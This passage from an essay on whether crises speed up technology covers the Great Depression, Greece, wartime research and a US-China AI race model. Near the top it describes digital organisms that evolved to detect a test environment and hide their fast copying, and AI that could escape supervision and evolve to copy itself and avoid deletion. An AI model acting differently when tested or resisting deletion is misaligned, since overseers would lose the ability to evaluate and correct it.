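where bars mark averages and E is the average over all agents. The first term is selection, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is any change made during copying. Hendrycks's argument concerns the first term, but developers can also act through the second. In the example above, if they find and retrain one in six of the offending agents before each round, the advantage disappears, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, and the trait slowly becomes rarer.

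The unit of selection matters as much as its strength. Breeders had usually picked the best individual layers, which can favour bullies. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole families of hens by how well they did together in crowded cages. Selection was strong throughout, and the hens became gentler. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in his flock fell from 68% to 9%, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

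But developers can select only on what they can measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. This unintentionally selected for organisms that recognised the test environment and stopped copying while in it, then copied quickly once outside.

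Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could become dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. A catastrophe that bankrupted careful developers, or left their systems running unmonitored, would make this more likely. Selection would then be as harsh as Land wants, but it would favour systems that are good at copying themselves and avoiding deletion, neither of which requires inventing anything.

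## Economic crisis: the Great Depression and Greece

A depression makes it harder for firms to survive, and many go bankrupt, but most of what technology depends on remains, including patents, textbooks, machines and engineers. If tougher competition between firms speeds up invention, the effect should be clearer in a depression than in a war or an earthquake.

### What slumps might do to invention

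Schumpeter thought that slumps aided creative destruction. In 1934, during the Depression, he wrote that "depressions are not simply evils, which we might attempt to suppress", because they adjust the economy to changes that have already taken place. Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour modeled the idea mathematically in *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (1994). In good times, a firm with outdated machines can stay in business. When demand falls, such firms close first, and their workers and customers become available to better firms.

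Firms may also have more time to invent in a slump. When there are few orders to fill, they lose less production if an engineer spends a month on a new design.

But a new design may bring in no money for years, and somebody has to fund it until then. An old company with poor products can outlast a young one with a brilliant product if only the old one has plenty of cash. Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined this in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), using records of about 13,000 French firms. When sales were poor, research took up a larger share of investment at firms that could borrow easily, but a smaller share at firms that had trouble getting credit. So Schumpeter's argument may well hold for a mild recession that leaves the banks healthy, but fail in a financial crisis.

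### American productivity from 1929 to 1941

The Great Depression cut American output by about 26%, and almost a third of the country's banks suspended business. Technology nevertheless advanced quickly. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argued that no comparable period in American history saw faster progress than 1929 to 1941. By his calculation, total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming grew by 2.31% a year, compared with 2.02% in the 1920s.

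This result depends on the choice of end year. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had compared 1929 with 1937 and concluded that productivity growth slowed. Field objected that 14.3% of the workforce was still unemployed in 1937, against 3.2% in 1929, and that measured productivity is lower when factories run well below capacity. He chose 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9%. Rearmament had begun by then, but the government had spent only 2.5% of what it would spend on the military between 1941 and 1945, so industry had little time to learn from war production.

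The improvement was especially large in some industries outside manufacturing.

| Growth in total factor productivity, % a year | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Private economy outside farming | 2.02 | 2.31 |
| Telephones | 1.60 | 2.01 |
| Electric utilities | 2.51 | 5.55 |
| Railroads | 1.63 | 2.91 |

Field restates his case in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), where he now puts productivity growth at almost 3% a year and gives three main reasons for it. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, which let them rearrange their machines and move into single-storey buildings. Companies' research staff grew from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. And governments built highways, bridges, dams and hundreds of airports, which made it cheaper to move goods.

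Other economists think Field overstates the growth. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, point out that Kendrick made too little allowance for schooling. High school enrollment among Americans aged 14 to 17 rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. Better-educated workers produce more even when technology doesn't change, and Kendrick's method counts much of that gain as technological progress. After correcting for this and covering more industries, Bakker and his colleagues estimate growth of 1.86% a year from 1929 to 1941 for the private economy, including farms. That is below their estimates of 1.98% for 1948–60 and 2.21% for 1960–73.

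After the correction, the 1930s probably no longer hold the record, but their growth was still well above the average of 1.3% a year that Bakker and his colleagues find for 1899 to 1941. A severe depression clearly didn't stop American technology from advancing.

### Did the slump cause any of it?

Even on Field's original figures, the Depression can account for little extra progress. Productivity rose by about 32% over the twelve years to 1941. At the 1920s growth rate, it would have risen by 27%, so it ended the period only 3.5% above the old trend. An accelerationist could reply that progress might have slowed without the Depression, but would then have to explain why it would have slowed.

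Most of the causes that Field identifies were at work before the crash. Factories did most of their electrification in the 1920s. Philo Farnsworth demonstrated electronic television in 1927, and DuPont hired Wallace Carothers, the chemist who later invented nylon, in 1928. Congress approved the Hoover Dam the same year. Growth in the country's stock of streets and highways slowed from 6% a year in the late 1920s to 4.3% a year between 1929 and 1941. Emergency spending did contribute, since New Deal money helped build the Grand Coulee Dam and the Pennsylvania Turnpike. But Field wrote in 2003 that the advances in chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery came "largely independently of the Depression".

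Field returned to the problem in *The Adversity/Hysteresis Effect* (2012), where he asked whether hardship had brought any benefit. He concluded that research laboratories and road building would have contributed about as much without the slump. The remaining possibility was that desperate firms had found better ways to use what they already had, and he found one industry where this clearly happened.

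American railroads entered the 1930s with huge debts and growing competition from cars and trucks. By the late 1930s, companies that owned about a third of the country's track were in receivership, and most of the others could borrow little. The railroads closed underused lines, scrapped a quarter of their freight cars and cut almost a third of their workers. They also agreed to let freight cars travel freely over one another's tracks, so that a car could pick up a new load at its destination instead of returning empty. In 1941 the railroads carried 6% more freight than in 1929, and each freight car did 42% more work.

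Field also compared 128 individual railroads. Output per worker rose by 56% on average, and it rose about four percentage points more at a railroad that cut its workforce by an extra ten percentage points. He takes this as a sign that managers had reorganised the work intelligently. The evidence seems weaker than he suggests, because on those averages a railroad that made the extra cuts would have carried roughly 12% less traffic than one that didn't. Many of the deeper cuts may have been a response to lost business.

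Railroads produced only about a twentieth of national income in 1929. So even if the Depression caused all of the rise in their productivity growth, from 1.63% to 2.91% a year, that rise added less than a tenth of a percentage point to national growth.

In *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (2006), Field reports that manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast during the Depression as in the 1920s, even though thousands of factories closed and the cleansing effect should have been clearest there. The closure of the weakest car plants did raise the industry's average productivity, but Field expects that much of this gain disappeared when demand recovered and less efficient plants resumed production.

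### The inventors who lost their backers

Large companies could pay for research out of their profits. Most American inventors in the 1920s worked for themselves, and they fared much worse.

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, studied 1.4 million patents that Americans filed between 1910 and 1949. They treated a county as hard hit if at least one of its banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, which happened in 71% of counties. They compared changes in patenting between hard-hit counties and other counties in the same state. Independent inventors' patents fell by 13% more in the hard-hit counties, and the gap lasted for 70 years. Young and inexperienced inventors suffered most.

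These inventors rarely borrowed from banks. They depended on wealthy people nearby, whose fortunes tended to collapse along with the local banks. Of 114 early investors in new technology firms that sold shares in Illinois, 66% lived in the same city as the firm they backed. Financial trouble predicted the drop in patents much better than unemployment or falling retail sales did, so a lack of money seems to have hurt the inventors more than a lack of customers.

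The comparison may understate the damage, because lending also fell in places where no bank failed. In *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, Mitchener and Richardson attribute about a third of the fall in bank lending from 1929 to 1932 to surviving banks that cut their loans during panics, more than twice the share they attribute to bank failures.

The banking crisis also hurt some company laboratories. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (2014), by Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, compares firms that had research laboratories in counties with healthy banks and in counties with distressed ones. Firms in the distressed counties produced fewer and less influential patents, particularly in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was modest because many of the most research-intensive firms were in counties with healthier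 banks or in industries that needed less capital.

Across the country, independent inventors filed 227,000 patents in the 1920s and 133,000 in the 1930s, while filings by firms rose from 156,000 to 172,000. The total fell by a fifth, when it should have risen if hardship generally made people more inventive.

The number of patents is an incomplete measure of innovation, since many patents are worthless. An earlier version of the research, *Crisis Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2020), also counted how often later patents cited each county's patents. It found no detectable difference in total citations between hard-hit counties and the rest, even though the hard-hit counties produced fewer patents. In Cook County, which contains Chicago and had an exceptionally bad banking crisis, the number of patents fell by 29% from the 1920s to the 1930s, but total citations rose by 34%.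 Some independent inventors took jobs with firms and continued inventing there.

This is decent evidence for Schumpeter's cleansing effect, because the slump mostly removed inventions of little value. But large, established firms gained ground in the hard-hit counties while new firms patented less, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by creative destruction. Schumpeter might not have seen this as a problem, because by 1942 he had come to regard big companies as the main source of innovation.

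Comparing counties can show that the worst-hit places did worse than others, but not what the Depression did to all of them at once. Independent inventors were already losing ground to company laboratories before 1929, and Babina and colleagues think the crisis sped up that change. The crisis may have altered who did the inventing more than how much useful invention there was.

### Greece after 2010

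Land used Greece, then in crisis, as an example of a democracy running out of other people's money. The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter between 2007 and 2013, a fall comparable to America's in the early 1930s. American output passed its 1929 level in 1936, but Greek output was still roughly 15% below its 2007 level in 2025.

A deep enough crisis can protect the weak firms that Schumpeter expected it to remove. In 2013, after years of depression, "zombie" firms held 28% of the capital in Greek business, according to *The Walking Dead?* (2017), an OECD paper by Müge Adalet McGowan, Dan Andrews and Valentine Millot. The paper defines zombies as firms at least ten years old whose profits have failed to cover their interest payments for three years running. Weak banks often prefer to keep lending to a failing customer, because closing it down would force them to admit a loss.

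Many skilled workers left Greece instead. Sophia Lazaretou of the Bank of Greece estimated in 2016 that more than 427,000 Greeks of working age had emigrated since 2008, from a country of about 11 million people. Lois Labrianidis and Manolis Pratsinakis found that around two thirds of those who left after 2010 had university degrees. American engineers in the 1930s had fewer places to go and less reason to leave. Field says chemists and engineers generally kept their jobs, and Babina and colleagues found no significant outflow of inventors from the counties with failing banks.

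The Greek evidence most favorable to accelerationism is the rise in research spending, from about 0.6% of GDP in 2010 to about 1.5% in the early 2020s. At first the share rose largely because GDP fell, by a fifth between 2010 and 2013, while spending in euros barely grew. Spending then roughly doubled, to about €3 billion in 2022, with substantial help from European Union funds. Patent applications also increased from a very low level. Greek applicants filed roughly 200 a year at the European Patent Office in the early 2020s, perhaps twice as many as before the crisis. Applicants from Sweden, which has a similar population, filed about 5,000.

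The extra research hasn't yet produced a visible technological recovery in the economy. Output per hour worked rose strongly in the United States during the Depression, but in Greece it fell and was still below its pre-crisis level more than a decade later. If Greece now grew one percentage point faster each year than it would have without the crisis, it would need about 30 years to make up a 26% loss. More encouragingly, more Greeks came home than left in 2023, and a few Greek technology companies have attracted large foreign buyers.

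The crisis did much less damage to technology worldwide than it did to Greece. A Greek engineer who moved to Munich could still invent things, possibly with better equipment. Emigration made the breakdown worse for Greece but softened its effect on other countries. It wouldn't soften the effect of a depression that hit the whole world at once.

Finland fared better. Its output fell by more than a tenth in the early 1990s, after a banking crisis and the loss of its trade with the Soviet Union, and unemployment rose from about 3% to 17%. The government cut other spending but protected research, and research spending grew from about 2% of GDP to more than 3% by the end of the decade. Nokia, a conglomerate that had made rubber boots and television sets, sold most of its other businesses and concentrated on mobile phones.

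Finland is probably the best case for the claim that a depression can help technology. The crisis gave Nokia a strong reason to choose among its businesses and gave Finnish politicians a reason to back new industries. Success also depended on a working state, good engineers and a mobile-phone business that Nokia had started building years before. Much of the gain was a shift of Finnish engineers and investors into an industry that was already growing worldwide.

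### Research after 2008

The global financial crisis of 2008 offers better data than the 1930s, although the slump was milder. Business spending on research in the OECD countries fell by about 4.5% in 2009, the largest drop on record. Governments made up part of the difference. The United States Congress, for example, gave the National Institutes of Health an extra $10.4 billion that year. In 2013, automatic budget cuts reduced the agency's funding by 5%, and laboratories that had hired people with the emergency money had to find other ways to pay them.

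In *Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown* (2020), Romain Duval, Gee Hee Hong and Yannick Timmer studied firms in several rich countries. Firms that entered the 2008 financial crisis with weak balance sheets had a larger and lasting fall in productivity growth than sounder firms, especially where credit tightened most. They also cut back more on research, software and other investments that don't produce physical assets. Nervous lenders are reluctant to finance these investments because they leave little that a bank can repossess if the firm defaults.

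Kilian Huber (2018) found something similar in Germany. Commerzbank, one of the country's largest banks, cut its lending after it lost money on investments abroad. Its business customers had not caused those losses, so comparing them with similar firms at other banks is a good test of the effects of credit. Commerzbank's customers employed fewer people and filed fewer patents.

Some firms did behave as Schumpeter would have hoped. In *Economic Crisis and Innovation* (2013), Daniele Archibugi, Andrea Filippetti and Marion Frenz followed about 2,500 British firms through the crisis. Most became less willing to increase their spending on innovation, but a small group spent more, including fast-growing new firms and companies that had been very innovative before the crisis. New firms can evidently take advantage of a crisis if they can still find the money.

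Productivity did not surge across the economy after the crisis. According to Field, American total factor productivity grew by 1.57% a year from 1995 to 2005, but by only 0.6% a year from 2005 to 2010. The crisis didn't cause all of the slowdown, because growth had already dropped to 0.4% a year between 2005 and 2007. But it didn't reverse the slowdown, and productivity growth in most rich countries remained disappointing throughout the 2010s.

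### If investment in AI collapsed

A crash in AI investment would affect progress toward a singularity more directly than a depression in Greece would, because AI is the technology most likely to lead to a singularity. At the start of 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects during the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, or about half a trillion dollars in total. Much of this was for data centres and the chips inside them.

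For years the largest technology companies paid for such projects mainly from profits, but they now borrow more. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl arranged about $27 billion of financing for a data centre in Louisiana. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February 2026. Oracle, which has much smaller profits, said the same month that it would raise $45–50 billion in 2026 by borrowing and selling shares.

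The borrowing affects how far the damage would spread. The dot-com crash of 2000 mainly hurt shareholders. American venture capital fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, but the banks stayed sound, and the crash fell within the ten years of rapid productivity growth that Field describes. If AI companies defaulted on enough debt to make banks wary of lending, firms unconnected to AI could lose credit too, as Commerzbank's customers did.

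Much of what the boom had paid for would survive, including trained models, software, published research, buildings, power lines and fibre-optic cables. Telecommunications companies went bankrupt after 2000 with most of their new fibre unused, and internet companies later bought capacity on it cheaply. However, Field notes in his work on booms and busts that equipment can move to a better owner but wears out fairly soon, whereas buildings last a long time but may be in the wrong place. A data centre far from customers, with its own gas turbines, could be hard to use for anything else. Field also compares idle workers and machines to unsold hotel rooms, because nobody can recover the output they would have produced.

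Chips would lose their value fastest, since companies usually write off servers within about six years. But computing capacity would shrink slowly at first. Suppose companies have doubled their stock of AI chips every year, each chip lasts five years, and all purchases stop. More than half of the chips would be less than a year old, so the stock would shrink by only 3% in the first year and by 23% over three years. Bankrupt owners would probably sell computing time cheaply, which could help universities and small firms.

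But without the crash, the stock of computing capacity would have grown eightfold in those three years. The crash would leave the world with about a tenth of the capacity it would otherwise have had. The largest training runs would probably stop growing first, along with orders for new chip factories and power stations. Young companies that depended on their next round of investment would close or sell themselves to larger ones. Alphabet could keep paying for AI research from its advertising income, much as DuPont paid for nylon in the 1930s, so a crash would probably concentrate the work in a few rich companies.

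Researchers short of chips would have a strong reason to use them more efficiently, as the railroads did with their freight cars. To make up for the missing capacity after three years, they would have to make AI software about ten times more efficient, on top of any improvement that would have come anyway. Software has improved much faster than freight trains ever did, but that was during the boom, when researchers had more computing power for their experiments every year.

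## War and rivalry between states

Depressions tend to leave inventors short of money, but a major war can increase their funding because a government that fears defeat will usually find the money. The American research programme of the Second World War is therefore the best available test of whether emergencies speed up technological progress.

### How the United States ran wartime research

In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Franklin Roosevelt a proposal for putting civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and a year later the programme became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. OSRD spent $536 million, or more than $9 billion in today's money. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put this at ten to a hundred times what the federal government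 had been investing in research.

Ideas for weapons came from OSRD's own scientists, from military officers and from Allied governments. A committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision. He insisted that projects help win the current war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. OSRD then looked for whoever could do good work fastest. It made no effort to spread its money widely, and ten states received 90% of it.

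OSRD contracted for research rather than finished devices. A university or company agreed to study a problem and report by a certain date, but could choose its own methods. Contracts often ran for only six months, and work usually began weeks or months before anyone signed them. Several firms at first refused to take part because the government would have decided who owned their inventions. OSRD then let most firms keep their patents in return for a free licence for military use. It kept control of patents in atomic research and where it had paid for the laboratory itself, as with radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

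When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD paid for several at once, a method that American officials copied for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. After Japan seized Java and cut off most of the quinine supply, OSRD's medical branch had more than 14,000 compounds tested against malaria. The drug that protected soldiers was atabrine, which a German company had sold before the war. The best product of the search was chloroquine, which German chemists had first made in 1934, but it arrived too late for the fighting.

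This was typical of OSRD, which mostly drew on knowledge that scientists had built up in peacetime and did little to add to it. James Conant, one of its leaders, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

### What the money left behind

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, measured OSRD's lasting effects. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research, then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, patenting grew no faster in the clusters that would later depend most on OSRD than in the others it funded.

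After the war, clusters funded by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) pulled ahead in patenting. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had 20% more patents by 1960, relative to its pre-war level, and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD money. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times that level.

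Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for why the effect lasted so long. Their results point to new firms starting up in the clusters, existing firms moving in from elsewhere, and inventors increasingly citing their neighbours' work. This is positive feedback of the kind Land describes, although a government programme started it. Later patents that built directly on OSRD inventions account for little of the effect, as do patents by OSRD's own contractors. Continued military funding doesn't explain it either, since the effect was about as large in clusters that got little government money after the war.

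The results are better evidence of a change in where Americans invented things, and in which fields, than of a change in how much they invented. Clusters that received only a little OSRD money declined after the war, which suggests that some research moved to the favoured places. All of the measurable benefit went to the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Gross and Sampat also found that in the fields OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting grew over 50% more in America than in Britain and France. But that comparison sets funded fields against unfunded ones, so it is also evidence of a change in direction, towards electronics and communications.

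The change in direction may still matter for a singularity, because computers and chips came out of those fields. But it required very little of the destruction that makes war a catastrophe, and MIT, for example, was never bombed. Congress could have voted the same money in peacetime, although an accelerationist can fairly reply that it never had.

### What the war began and what it hurried

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, nine months before the war. Physicists soon realised that a chain reaction might be possible, and Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium in 1939. The idea behind the atomic bomb therefore came before the war, but the war led a government to pay for the bomb before anyone knew how to build one.

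By May 1942, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development was backing five ways to make the explosive material for an atomic bomb, three for separating uranium and two for producing plutonium. That December a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Army built full-sized plants anyway and tested a bomb in July 1945, about a decade before civilian nuclear power. The project cost about $2 billion. In peacetime, no government was likely to spend so much on five unproven methods, so the war probably brought the bomb forward by many years.

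Computers are a more complicated case. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which the American Economic Association describes as the first general-purpose digital computer. The Army wanted it to calculate the paths of shells, but engineers didn't finish it until after the war ended. In Britain, codebreakers were using Colossus, an electronic machine, by early 1944. The government kept it secret until the 1970s, so few later designers could learn from it.

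Several people had started on computers before their countries entered the war. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936. John Atanasoff was building an electronic calculator at Iowa State College by 1939, but abandoned it in 1942 to do war work. Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, and Allied bombs destroyed it in 1943. German officials declined to fund an electronic successor because it would have taken too long to be useful in the war. The war therefore paid for some work on computers, but it also kept some of that work secret and interrupted or destroyed other projects.

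The transistor has a similar history. William Shockley was trying to make a semiconductor amplifier at Bell Labs in 1939, but the war interrupted his work. Meanwhile, radar engineers learned to purify silicon and germanium, which helped his colleagues make the first transistor in 1947. It is hard to say whether the war sped up or delayed the transistor. It probably did speed up the early computers, but only by a few years, since people in at least three countries were already working on them.

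### What mobilisation did to factories

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that American manufacturing as a whole became less productive during the war. Shipyards and aircraft plants did get faster with practice, and many economists have thought that the war taught American industry to produce more efficiently.

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) compares 1941 with 1948 because price controls and the huge output of weapons make the years in between hard to measure. He calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.40% a year until 1948. He finds that the decline was steepest during the fighting, at 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945.

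Factories had to switch suddenly to goods they had never made, and then switch back. Materials ran short, so firms hoarded them, and production lines stopped and started. Workers who had learned to build one bomber had to start over when the Air Force wanted a different model. The later B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, and since neither was sold on an open market, economists can't easily say whether it was three times as good. Most of what workers learned was specific to products that the country soon stopped making.

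Manufacturing productivity fell by 9% between 1941 and 1948. At its pre-war pace it would have risen by 24%, so it ended the period 27% below its pre-war trend. Under the break-even condition, closing that gap would have taken 31 years of growth at one percentage point above the pre-war rate.

This probably overstates the damage to technology. Field finds that output per hour of work hardly changed. Productivity fell because the stock of plant and machinery grew by almost 7% a year, and much of it was useless for making civilian goods. The figure therefore mostly measures waste rather than a loss of technical knowledge. Productivity growth might also have slowed from its pre-war pace without the war.

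Some economists still disagree with Field, including Robert Gordon, who has long credited the war with lasting gains. The best evidence for their view comes from *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), which studied individual aircraft production lines. To separate cause from effect, it used changes in the kinds of aircraft the military wanted. Plants that received more orders became more productive, mainly those already close to full capacity. They improved their methods, passed work to other firms and cut absenteeism.

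Both findings can be true, because pressure made particular plants better at building aircraft while the wider upheaval wasted more than those plants gained. Figures for the rest of the economy fit Field's view. In *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, Field (2008) reports that productivity outside farming grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. The post-war boom did not bring unusual progress either, since Bakker and his colleagues put growth in 1948–60 only slightly above that of 1929–41.

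### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The United States had the advantage of fighting abroad. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examines science in Germany and Austria, which lost both scientists and laboratories. From 1933 the Nazis dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome university scientists, and during the war Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many staff but few buildings, and others the reverse, so Waldinger could compare the two kinds of loss.

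Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments normally differ, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by only 0.05. The departments that lost buildings recovered, but those that lost scientists were still behind decades later. A department can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but when it loses an outstanding physicist, it also loses the good physicists that person would have attracted and trained.

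The dismissals were peacetime persecution, but wars also kill scientists. Henry Moseley, who had worked out how to order the chemical elements by the charge of their nuclei, died at Gallipoli in 1915, aged 27. Waldinger's results suggest that a catastrophe's effect on technology depends much more on what happens to a fairly small number of people than on how many buildings it destroys.

Other countries gained some of the scientific expertise that Germany lost. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger estimated in 2014 that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of the German Jewish chemists who had fled to the United States. Several refugee physicists helped build the atomic bomb. But they could do this only because another country was safe, rich and willing to take them.

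War can also harm science by cutting researchers off from one another's work. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger showed in 2018 that scientists on both sides of the First World War lost touch with the other side's latest research, partly because the victors boycotted German scientists after the war. Scientists who had relied most on foreign research then published less and contributed less to new technology.

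### Rivalry among Europe's states

A longer-run historical argument, which puts less weight on particular wars, is that Europe overtook the rest of the world because it had many competing states, while a single empire usually ruled China. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Koyama traces a long line of historians and economists who have made versions of this argument.

War alone can't be the explanation, because it was common in premodern societies everywhere (Scheidel 2017, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*). *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman 2012) argues that even competition is not enough, and models when it leads to better weapons.

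In the model, two rulers fight over a prize worth P. Each chooses how much military effort to make, and the chance of winning equals a ruler's share of the total effort. A unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂. If each makes the most profitable choice given what the other does, their total effort is

P/(c₁ + c₂),

and the first ruler can expect a gain of P × (c₂/(c₁ + c₂))².

Two evenly matched rulers can each expect a quarter of the prize. If military effort costs the second ruler three times as much as it costs the first, the second can expect only a sixteenth of the prize, and total effort falls by half. Keeping an army also has a fixed cost. If this exceeds a sixteenth of the prize, the second ruler won't fight, and the first has little reason to spend anything.

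Hoffman adds that rulers learn by doing, so weapons improve where rulers put the most effort into them. Europe's kings were closely matched, fought for large prizes and could raise taxes easily. According to his later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, they spent most of their money on war and only a tiny share on palaces like Versailles. China's emperors often had no equally strong rival nearby. Their most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use.

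This explains Europe's lead in guns and warships well, but it doesn't explain steam engines or vaccines, which rulers did not commission. In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel argues more broadly that Europe prospered because nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned. He told Stanford News (2019) that fragmentation and competition eventually brought great advances in knowledge and welfare, despite the suffering they caused.

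If the fall of the western Roman Empire sped up technology, the benefit took about 1,300 years to appear, which weakens what at first looks like the best historical case for accelerationism. The empire fell in the fifth century, and the Industrial Revolution began in the eighteenth. For several of the centuries in between, western Europeans built less well and traded less than the Romans had, so many generations would have been right to call the collapse a setback.

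Besides fighting, Scheidel's explanation includes the "exit options" that competing states offered to dissidents, minorities and owners of capital, as quoted in a Cato Institute review. René Descartes did most of his work in the Dutch Republic, out of reach of the French authorities. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, skilled French weavers took their methods to Prussia and England. No European king could suppress an idea everywhere, as an emperor could have. This required separate states, at least some of them peaceful enough to be worth moving to.

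Europe is a single case, so the argument is hard to test. Fragmentation may have been necessary for an industrial revolution, but it clearly wasn't sufficient, since India was often divided and didn't have one, and Europe was divided for a thousand years before it did.

### Rivalry without the destruction

The places that suffered most from Europe's wars didn't benefit most from the rivalry between its states. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands, and Germany industrialised late. Britain, which industrialised first, fought often in the eighteenth century, but mostly at sea or abroad. Britain also had cheap coal and high wages, so its safety doesn't fully explain its early start, but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if destruction helped.

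The Cold War separates the effects of rivalry from those of war more clearly, because the United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades without fighting each other directly. The Apollo and Minuteman missile programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, at prices few private customers would have paid. The internet grew out of a Pentagon-funded network. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied defence research in rich countries and found that when government funding for research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending there rose by 5–6%. This is some of the best evidence that rivalry can increase the total amount of research as well as redirect it.

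The same rivalry did much less for Soviet technology. The Soviet Union spent a far larger share of its income on its military than the United States did, yet by the late 1960s its planners had decided to copy IBM's computers instead of designing their own. Fear of a rival can lead a government to spend more, but that doesn't guarantee good research.

### The United States and China

In late 2026 the strongest AI models are American, and Chinese ones are some months behind. In Hoffman's model, a close contest for a large prize should produce great effort, and politicians in both countries talk as if they were in such a contest. The American government's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. That November, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science described in the order as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

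Rivalry has increased public spending. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry, and in 2024 China started a chip fund of about $47 billion. But the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had such a large effect partly because the American government had spent so little on research before. AI companies already have a lot of money. Amazon alone expected to invest more than five times as much in 2026 as the Manhattan Project cost, which was about $35 billion in today's money. Companies are investing mostly to win customers and beat other American companies, so they would probably spend most of this money even without the rivalry with China.

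Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, although it has since loosened some of the rules. An accelerationist could point out that the shortage made Chinese engineers inventive. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that the final training run of one of its models had used only 2,048 Nvidia chips, of a type weakened to comply with the rules, and had cost under $6 million. It published its methods, so developers everywhere could use them. This looks like a case of need driving invention. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the chip embargo was the company's main problem, and the controls pushed Chinese investors to rebuild an industry that already existed elsewhere.

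Hoffman's model implies that handicapping a rival slows both sides. Raising China's cost of effort makes a Chinese victory less likely, so the United States needs less effort to stay ahead. Competition between American companies may well hide this effect, but the effect is still a reason to doubt that a more hostile rivalry always speeds up progress.

Rivalry also weakens the case for caution. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." This is essentially Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else take the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem. In the model, developers take more risks when there are more of them and when they are more hostile to one another. Knowing how far ahead or behind they are can increase the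 risks they take further.

A simpler example shows how much hostility matters. Suppose two states are racing to build a superintelligence. A careful winner has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hurried winner has a 20% chance. Two states that behave alike are equally likely to win, but a hurried state beats a careful one nine times in ten. A safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The table gives a state's expected score when it values its rival's safe victory at 20 and at 80.

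| The state's choice | Rival's victory worth 20, rival careful | Rival's victory worth 20, rival hurried | Rival's victory worth 80, rival careful | Rival's victory worth 80, rival hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 57 | 24 | 86 | 67 |
| Hurried | 74 | 48 | 80 | 72 |

If defeat is worth only 20, a state does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. Both states therefore hurry and score 48, though they would have scored 57 if both had been careful. If defeat is worth 80, a state does best by being careful when its rival is careful, so both can stay careful as long as each trusts the other. Both will hurry if either expects the other to hurry.

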